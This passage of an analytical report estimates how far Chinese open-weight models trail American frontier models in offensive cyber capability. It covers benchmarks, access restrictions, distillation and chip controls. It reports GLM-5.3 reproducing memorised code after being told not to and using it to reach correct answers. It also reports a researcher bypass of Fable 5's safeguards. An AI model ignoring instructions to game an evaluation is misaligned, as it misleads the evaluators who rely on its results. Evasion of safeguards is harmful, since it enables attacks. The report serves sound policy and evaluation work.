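| November | A Security, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3; five closed models | Planted flaws in web applications, three runs | 93% and 86%, against 86% for the best closed model |

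AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on that network was longer than the estimated range.

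The lag on narrow tasks doesn't seem to depend on AISI's small token limit. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and 50 million tokens for each, the same closed models were the closest matches. On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled.

AISI and CAISI did not estimate K3's lag in months, but the network test suggests it is roughly five. K3 averaged 17 steps in July 2026, and Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16. K3 was also ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps.

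K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, which makes it look weaker than its overall ExploitBench score does. That score is partial credit for earlier steps, such as crashes, which are often useless to an attacker on their own. A follower can therefore raise its score considerably without becoming more dangerous, then become much more dangerous with one further gain, arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3 seems to have made that gain within a month of K3's release.

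### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 410 attempts correspond to ten for each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 per cent of them and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could range from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 in Mythos Preview's. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

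This near-tie is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits, but the two models may not tie under a different counting method. Mythos Preview's 56 successes amount to fewer than six flaws in an average pass through the 41, while a penetration tester's review of the evidence credits the same model with full control on 16 to 18 flaws. Counting a flaw as solved after any successful attempt gives a higher total than averaging over all attempts. Anthropic may also have used a stricter definition of a complete exploit.

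Anthropic also tested the models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 gained full control over which instructions the program ran in four of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Four successes are too few to measure a rate precisely, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 can do something GLM-5.2 could not.

Other trials involved human researchers. In one, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's files. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build a browser exploit. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Both trials help show what an expert could do with these models, but they are weak evidence about the lag because Anthropic did not report how Mythos Preview would have done with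 the same help.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with Z.ai, has defended restricted access, and argues in its post that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without adequate safeguards, an argument that is stronger if the model is dangerous. But the other evidence on exploit development is broadly consistent with Anthropic's results. Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

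Even if GLM-5.3 exactly matched Mythos Preview, it would still be behind, because Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest American model by September. The leading models that AISI and CAISI tested in July scored 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench.

### Four months or six

The disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI may come partly from the frontier's jump in April. GLM-5.3 appeared a little over four months after Mythos Preview and a little over six months after the February models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If its score lies between theirs and Mythos Preview's, its lag can reasonably be put at four months, counting from the first closed model to reach its level (Mythos Preview), or at six, counting from the strongest closed models it has fully matched (the February ones).

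The choice of tests probably affects the measured lag as well. Epoch AI's index combines exploit development with network attacks and whole intrusions, where Chinese models have done worse. If a follower is four months behind at one skill and eight at another, its overall lag depends on how much weight each skill receives.

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree on whether followers are further behind in security than in general ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cyber skill, where it matched Opus 4.6, and by six months in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cyber skill, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, than in general ability, where the average lag was four months. The estimates cover different models and periods, so neither pattern is strong evidence that Chinese developers are unusually good or bad at security.

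### The kind of task

Followers do best at finding flaws in small or well-defined targets and worst at carrying an attack through a network.

#### Finding flaws

In A Security's test, each simulated web application contained 14 flaws, and the company's agent system gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run, or 13 of 14. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 per cent, or 12 of 14. Only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs.

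The leading models therefore differed by about one flaw per application. The scaffold had already narrowed the search, and the test included neither Anthropic's models nor OpenAI's restricted ones. Still, the test is good evidence that followers can do this particular job cheaply. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, excluding the cost of finding the leads and coordinating the agents. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others, which would worry a company testing a live system more than an attacker.

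Earlier tests gave similar results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigation and discovery. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives Semgrep's figures for one type of website flaw, on which GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of about 39 per cent and Claude Code had 32 to 37 per cent. F1 combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so scores below 40 per cent mean that every system missed many flaws or raised many false alarms. *Alert* presents the Semgrep result as a match for Mythos, which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

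Smaller private tests suggest that Chinese and American models also fail on different tasks. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on a test of finding and exploiting flaws that the testers had already discovered. One of these flaws let an attacker take over accounts at an American bank. *deepseek v4 thinks different*, by the same testers, reports that GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro together matched Opus 4.7 on ten such scenarios, because each solved some that the other missed. The pair had twice the token budget of a single model, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

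#### Attacking networks

The gap is wider on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete intrusion. GLM-5.2 did best on short tasks and completed none of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular reported that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13.

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios from a different set, so the two results don't give an exact ratio. GLM-5.3 seems to trail older models too. Irregular counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once, so GLM-5.3's average success rate over all its runs was at most 3 in 13, or 23 per cent. Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, scored 29.2 per cent. If the scenarios were of similar difficulty, GLM-5.3 was more than four months behind on this test.

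The first completed scenario gives another estimate of the lag. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that no model with published results at the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed one. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) dates the closed models' progress on these scenarios from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. K3 followed about seven months later, in July. By the time K3 had completed one scenario, the leaders had completed many more.

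Irregular thinks the remaining gap is more about reliability over long operations than knowledge of security. K3 did well on Irregular's short technical tasks but completed no tasks on FrontierCyber, where models must find and demonstrate new flaws in real systems.

Vals AI's results show the same pattern within one test. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains that the 73 and 81 per cent scores are averages over two scenarios. Mediafax gives the counts for the harder one, which are enough to estimate the scores for the other.

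| Scenario | DeepSeek | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Break into one company through its public website | About 78% (calculated) | About 75% (calculated) |
| Break into one company, then use it to reach another | 21 of 31 goals (68%) | 27 of 31 goals (87%) |
| Average | 73% | 81% |

The calculation assumes both scenarios count equally. DeepSeek seems to have been slightly ahead on the easier network and 19 points behind on the harder one, so the average difference of 8 points would describe neither well. The percentages also measure the share of separate goals reached, and a model can reach two-thirds of the goals in an attack without obtaining what the attacker wanted.

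### Test conditions that change the gap

#### Saturated tests

Followers can appear to match the leaders when a test is too easy to separate them. Axios reports that, in Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. CyberGym is close to saturated, so the models' scores there differ by only a few points, and differences in scaffolds could reverse the ranking.

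A test can also be too hard to measure a lag. For most of 2025, CyScenarioBench would have shown no gap between an American frontier model and a much weaker follower, because both would have scored zero. Each test measures a lag well only while some models can do part of it and none can do nearly all of it.

#### Budgets and effort

The token budget can matter more than the choice of model. A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, used 291 tasks to estimate time horizons. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. In the study, the frontier's horizon doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than any of the lags measured in 2026. A follower tested with the larger budget could therefore score higher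 than a leader tested with the smaller one.

Most of these comparisons gave both sides the same number of tokens, which is a sensible way to measure ability but less useful for judging what an attacker can afford. Vals AI paid $2 to $3 for a run with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 for one with GPT-6 Sol, so one run with the American model cost as much as about six to 23 runs with the Chinese one.

Testers also differ in how much they adjust a model's instructions, tools and settings to get good results. AISI did little of this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which removes most refusals, but the public could not use those versions. An ordinary customer who asked the released versions for exploits would have found a smaller gap, or none.

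Even careful testers get slightly different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in its joint report with AISI two weeks later. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

#### Recalled code

A model can also do well because it remembers the program it is examining. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version. Remembering the code doesn't help in this way with an old, undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version contains the flaw too.

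In some of the runs counted in the 80 per cent, the recalled code gave the model an early clue. In others, it supported a finding the model had already made. Some of these runs would probably have succeeded without the recalled code, though the test could not show which, so the figure probably overstates the share of successes that were worthless.

GLM-5.3 broke no rules in these runs, but in separate tests by Irregular it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Telling the model not to recall code is therefore not enough to fix such a test. Cutting off internet access is not enough either, because the code is already in the model's parameters. Testers can avoid the problem by using programs written after the model was trained, as A Security did.

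Irregular had also seen closed models use recalled code, so such recall doesn't explain away GLM-5.3's progress. It makes all models' scores less reliable, but it changes the measured lag only if one group of models recalls more code than the other.

CAISI's software tests are weak evidence that followers seem closer to the frontier than they are when tested on familiar material. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a public test based on well-known projects, but 38 points behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a test the model could not have seen. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench also differ in other ways, and strong models have less room to pull ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

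### A moving frontier

The leaders kept improving while evaluators tested GLM-5.3. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected research section in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of the summer, failed every time.

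GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models had to study unfamiliar systems, design experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended, because a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off some Windows defences for technical reasons. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models could break into any well-defended company, but the network gives evaluators a harder test, on which the newest American models differ sharply from those of a few months earlier.

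The July comparisons are a poor guide to the current gap. K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and by then four closed models had completed it. A follower could soon match the leaders' scores on that network and still fail completely on Zero Energy, so testers who kept using the older network would wrongly conclude that the gap had closed.

### Converting a lag into task length

A lag is easier to interpret when converted into the length of task that each side can complete. If the leader's time horizon doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the follower's horizon is

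2^(−*L*/*D*)

of the leader's. AISI's estimate of the doubling time is 4.7 months. A lag of four months leaves the follower at 2^(−4/4.7), or about 55 per cent of the leader's task length. A lag of seven months leaves it at about 36 per cent. Lyptus Research found that open models trailed by 5.7 months and that horizons doubled in the same time, which puts the follower at exactly half.

If the lag stays constant, so do these percentages, but the difference in hours grows. The table starts with a leader whose horizon is two hours, which is AISI's estimate for the frontier with 2.5 million tokens.

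| | Leader | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.9 to 1.3 hours |
| After one year | 11.7 hours | 6.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 5.2 to 7.6 hours |
| After two years | 69 hours | 38 hours | 25 hours | 31 to 44 hours |

These are projections of a trend, not forecasts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already above the trend, and a follower may be better or worse at long tasks than its overall lag suggests. The network results suggest it is often worse.

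Whether followers have been catching up also depends on the doubling time. If it was 4.7 months throughout, followers that were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 were at 41 to 23 per cent of the leader's task length, so the move to 55 to 36 per cent is a clear improvement. But in November 2025 AISI thought the horizon was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the followers were at 59 to 42 per cent in 2025 and have since lost a little ground, even though their lag in months fell. The first calculation is more reliable because the 4.7-month estimate uses later data and covers most of 2025. The second shows that the gap in task length can widen while the lag in months shrinks, because each month of lag is a larger gap when the frontier moves faster.

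Whether the lag in months or the gap in task hours matters more depends on whether the target's defences improve. If an office network would take an expert 20 hours to break into and nobody improves it, a follower with a constant lag will be able to attack it four to seven months after the leader, even as the gap in hours grows. If the defenders keep strengthening the network with the leader's newest models, the task gets longer every month, and a follower that can only handle tasks half as long as the leader's may never be able to break in.

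## What restricting access delays

A lag of a few months helps defenders only if they repair their systems before the followers catch up, so governments and developers have reason to lengthen it. In 2026 they restricted the use of models, possession of their weights (the trained model's parameters), and access to the chips that train and run them.

| Restriction | Example | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open |
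|---|---|---|---|
| On using a model | Project Glasswing; the June order on Claude Fable 5 | Attacking with the model, or distilling it | Training a rival model by other means |
| On obtaining weights | American developers keep the weights of their best models secret | Running a private copy without filters or monitoring, or training it further | Using or distilling the model through its developer's service |
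| On buying or renting chips | The American licence rule of 19 November | Pre-training large models, and running any model on a large scale | Running a few copies of a downloaded model |

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it. Developers can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that increasingly capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

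### From April to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders |
| Later in April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
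| June, during the suspension | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, and 360 announces its agent system |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3, with the weights to follow on 27 July |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 5 November | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 19 November | New American licence rules for chips take effect |
| 23 November | Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 |

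Mythos Preview's skill at attacking networks was exclusive for only a few weeks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to ordinary customers with safeguards, matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's main simulated network. But GPT-5.5 was much weaker at building exploits, so Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview kept more of that skill out of general use.

No law required OpenAI to wait, and the order of 2 June made testing before release voluntary. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China is*, the White House first drafted a 90-day testing period, then cut it to 30 days because it feared losing ground to China. The order gave the government no power to block a release, but ten days later the government used export law to stop one.

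### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both for foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

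Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension kept nothing in the Amazon report from Chinese developers, because one of their models, Kimi K2.7, could already identify the flaws and write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and a government could still reasonably worry that a bypass for minor flaws would lead to one for serious flaws.

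Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Defenders therefore lost both models for two to three weeks, and afterwards the filter on the public model blocked more of their work.

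The legal basis for repeating the order is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law because it covered merely using a model. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this requires a "release" of the technology itself. Handing over a model's weights would probably be a release, but a user who types a question receives an answer without seeing the weights.

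The government could argue that distillation makes the two equivalent, since a rival that trains on enough of the model's answers can reproduce some of its skill. The essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind.

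### What people expected

IAPS made the most specific forecast. Assuming China was about seven months behind, it expected rivals to match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November, or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks in June, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-development test in August, so both dates were about three months too late for those skills. For network attacks, November may have been too early, since Kimi K3 still trailed even the early version of Mythos Preview in July.

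A much wider forecast, attributed to Logan Graham of Anthropic, was that other developers would catch up within six months to two years of April 2026, which means between October 2026 and April 2028. If the standard is exploit development, GLM-5.3 arrived two months before that period began. A Chinese model that equals Mythos Preview at every stage of an attack could still arrive within it.

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, was more confident. Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* reports that when Elon Musk predicted a Chinese model of Fable 5's class for "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", but gave no date. His company's GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in exploit development, but trailed Fable 5 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own results. Tang was therefore right about a model with Mythos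 Preview's skill at exploits, but in November it was still unclear whether he was right about one with Fable 5's full range of abilities.

American estimates were mostly longer. In June the former White House adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Fortune (2026) reports that when K3 appeared in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months. K3 approached them on popular benchmarks, though not on cyber tests. Most of these forecasts gave a single date, which can't describe a follower that catches up at different speeds in different skills.

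### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a model sends it a large number of prompts and collects the answers. It discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the quantity

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the new model assigns to each token of the stronger model's answer. The new model becomes more likely to answer the same way, and copies the intermediate steps too if the answer includes them.

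Only prompts that receive a useful answer can contribute to the sum. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, the distiller will discard the refusals, and its own model will get no direct practice at writing exploits, however many ordinary programming answers it trains on.

Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. Anthropic also sets them to block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin". Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so someone who tried to collect Fable 5's exploits would often get a weaker model's answer or another refusal.

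The Decoder suggests this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. AISI and CAISI had tested the American models without their outer safeguards, which revealed skills that a distiller could hardly have copied through the public service.

This is a plausible account of K3, but a follower can apparently correct the weakness quickly. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro became far better at exploits through more post-training, even though the company had removed security material from that training. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation too. If that is true, filters did not keep GLM-5.3 from nearly matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, probably because Z.ai did its own training in which the model practised on software flaws. A leader's filters can deny a follower ready-made examples of exploits, but they can't stop it from copying general coding skill and doing the security training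 on its own.

### The allegations against Moonshot

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would help each account pass for an ordinary customer. These numbers come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders cannot check.

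At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 10 trillion Microsoft used for the series that includes its small security model. That would be far too little to replace pre-training, but enough to be useful in post-training, where a few good examples can matter a lot.

The White House went further after K3 appeared. On 22 July its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which export controls keep from China, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios published no evidence for these allegations. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected. *White House* (Stan, 2026)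 reports that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with Kratsios's account.

Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, as joking that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

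Xia left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the suspension. Kratsios also claimed only that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3, which could mean during a late stage of post-training. Even so, under three weeks of access is very little, so some experts doubted that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Older Claude models had been available for much longer, so distillation from those is more plausible.

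The best independent evidence supports only this weaker claim. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3 could have learned this from distilled answers or from the many Claude conversations posted online, and neither explanation would point to Fable in particular. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones (The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*), but he gave no details that would let anyone check.

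A later report suggests that distillation matters to at least one Chinese developer. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. An unnamed person told Reuters that the delay was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

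### Whether defenders gained time

Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws with Mythos Preview, but there is less evidence of repairs. In the clearest case, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox in April, most of them found by Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also counted a rise in disclosures among participating organisations, which suggests repairs because organisations usually publish serious flaws when a fix is ready.

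A fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. IAPS cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 per cent installed updates at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about interrupting operations. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. By IAPS's figures, the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026.

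The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly its beneficiaries install updates. Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw and two more to repair it, and followers reach the same capability after four months. Everyone who updates monthly will be protected in time, but only a third of those who update quarterly will be, if their update dates are evenly spread. A seven-month lead would protect all of them. Most of the benefit of the extra three months would go to organisations that update slowly, such as water companies, rather than to users of browsers that update themselves.

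The water company was also less likely to have a supplier in the programme. IAPS noted that Glasswing's first participants seemed to include no large makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens or Rockwell. The later expansion added Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among others.

The feared wave of attacks has not followed so far. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that reports of flaws had reached record levels without a proportionate rise in attacks. The delay may explain this, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new tools, or not have needed them while old weaknesses remained open.

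AI-built attacks also occurred while access to the best model was restricted. In May, Google confirmed that a criminal had used a frontier model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic later described a Chinese-speaking group, including two apparent undergraduates, that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic does not allow access to Claude from China, so people clearly get around restrictions on use.

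Restricting access also disadvantages defenders outside the chosen group. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to anticipate new kinds of attack, and feared that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to do this as Chinese models improved. On balance, the delay probably helped large software companies that had access and could update their products quickly. There is little evidence that it helped hospitals, utilities and small open-source projects nearly as much.

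### Chip controls

Controls on chips work more slowly than controls on use, because a developer can keep using the chips it already has. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are held back mainly by a shortage of computing power, and that they stay close through distillation and gaps in the controls. Anthropic would benefit from tighter rules on its rivals, but the reports from November partly support its argument.

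The rule of 19 November closed one of these gaps, in which Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

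Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, it expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, and Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later. These are predictions by unnamed people about a rule that was a week old. Moonshot was also already looking for more computing power in Europe, which the rule's list of countries does not cover.

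A chip shortage has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that Z.ai planned to release in November. GLM-5.4, planned for the same month and built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, came out on the 23rd. Tighter chip rules seem likely to delay larger base models while leaving followers able to improve the ones they have. GLM-5.3 gained its skill at exploits through improvements to an existing model, so chip controls may delay cyber capability less than they delay general progress.

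The United States has also held back from stricter measures. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding them to the trade blacklist, but the administration delayed the move in June to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Whether restriction speeds up substitutes

The opposing argument is that shutting China out gives it a reason to build its own systems sooner. Zhou Hongyi argued along these lines when he complained about China's exclusion from Project Glasswing. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned of "one-way transparency" if China had no equivalent. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new threat and criticised export controls and closed models.

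Both statements are good evidence of motive but weak evidence that losing access sped up the work. Moonshot's six-month cycle began well before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only about ten weeks after the April announcement, too soon to have planned and trained a large base model in response. 360 was already reporting flaws found with AI shortly after the announcement, so it must have begun work earlier. Being shut out of Glasswing may have affected how 360 presented its system more than when it built the system.

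Chips are a better candidate for this effect. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which would give those firms a customer that had preferred Nvidia. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, although developers would want a more efficient design with or without export controls. Tech Buzz China Insider says American controls may no longer prevent China from training state-of-the-art models on largely domestic technology. But for now, Moonshot believes the computing power available in China could not make up for what it would lose abroad.

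Restriction could therefore delay followers by a year or two but leave them with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Anyone who values the delay has to weigh it against a later loss of leverage, and a few months of evidence from 2026 is too little to estimate that loss.

### One history without a comparison

The delay due to restriction is the difference between the date the followers actually arrive and the date they would have arrived if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. Nobody knows the second date, because only the first can be observed.

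The closest available comparison suggests that restricting access caused no delay, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 openly from February, and GLM-5.2 matched it on short tasks four months later. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits about four months later. The two cases were measured on different skills, and Mythos Preview was a much larger advance. Followers also had GPT-5.5 to learn from throughout, and Fable 5 from July. Without the restriction, they might have needed only two months to come as close to Mythos Preview.

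Epoch AI's trend line is another rough yardstick. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, so the frontier as a whole would normally have reached that level around November 2026. Followers trailing by the usual four to seven months would have reached it between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 reached it in August 2026 on one test of exploit development. Anthropic's announcement may have spurred Chinese developers on, they may have learned from other American models, or the test may overstate their progress.

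A better test would compare how far several followers lag in skills that filters block and in skills that filters allow, before and after a developer tightens its filters. If the filters cause delay, the lag should grow in the blocked skills and stay about the same in the others. Existing measurements are too inconsistent for this test, since CAISI and Epoch AI disagree even on whether followers are further behind in security than in general ability.

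### Chips and the number of attacks

Even after a follower has a model that can carry out an attack, it still needs chips to use it often. IAPS argues that computing power therefore gives a state an advantage in operations as well as in training. If an actor can process *T* tokens a day, each attempt takes *t* tokens and a share *p* of attempts succeed, its expected number of successful attacks per day is

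*N* = *Tp* / *t*.

A shortage of chips and a less reliable model multiply each other's effect. Suppose a leader can process a trillion tokens a day, a follower can process a fifth as many, and each attempted attack takes 100 million tokens. On AISI's network, the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one of ten. At those rates, the leader would complete about 6,500 attacks a day and the follower 200. The daily capacities are invented, and K3's success rate is very uncertain.

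The Insider reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July, a few days after K3's launch, because it lacked computing power. But a government could take priority over paying customers, and attackers can rent chips abroad or run cheap models such as DeepSeek's. Chip limits are therefore more of an obstacle to a state that wants to attack thousands of organisations at once than to a criminal group with a few dozen victims.

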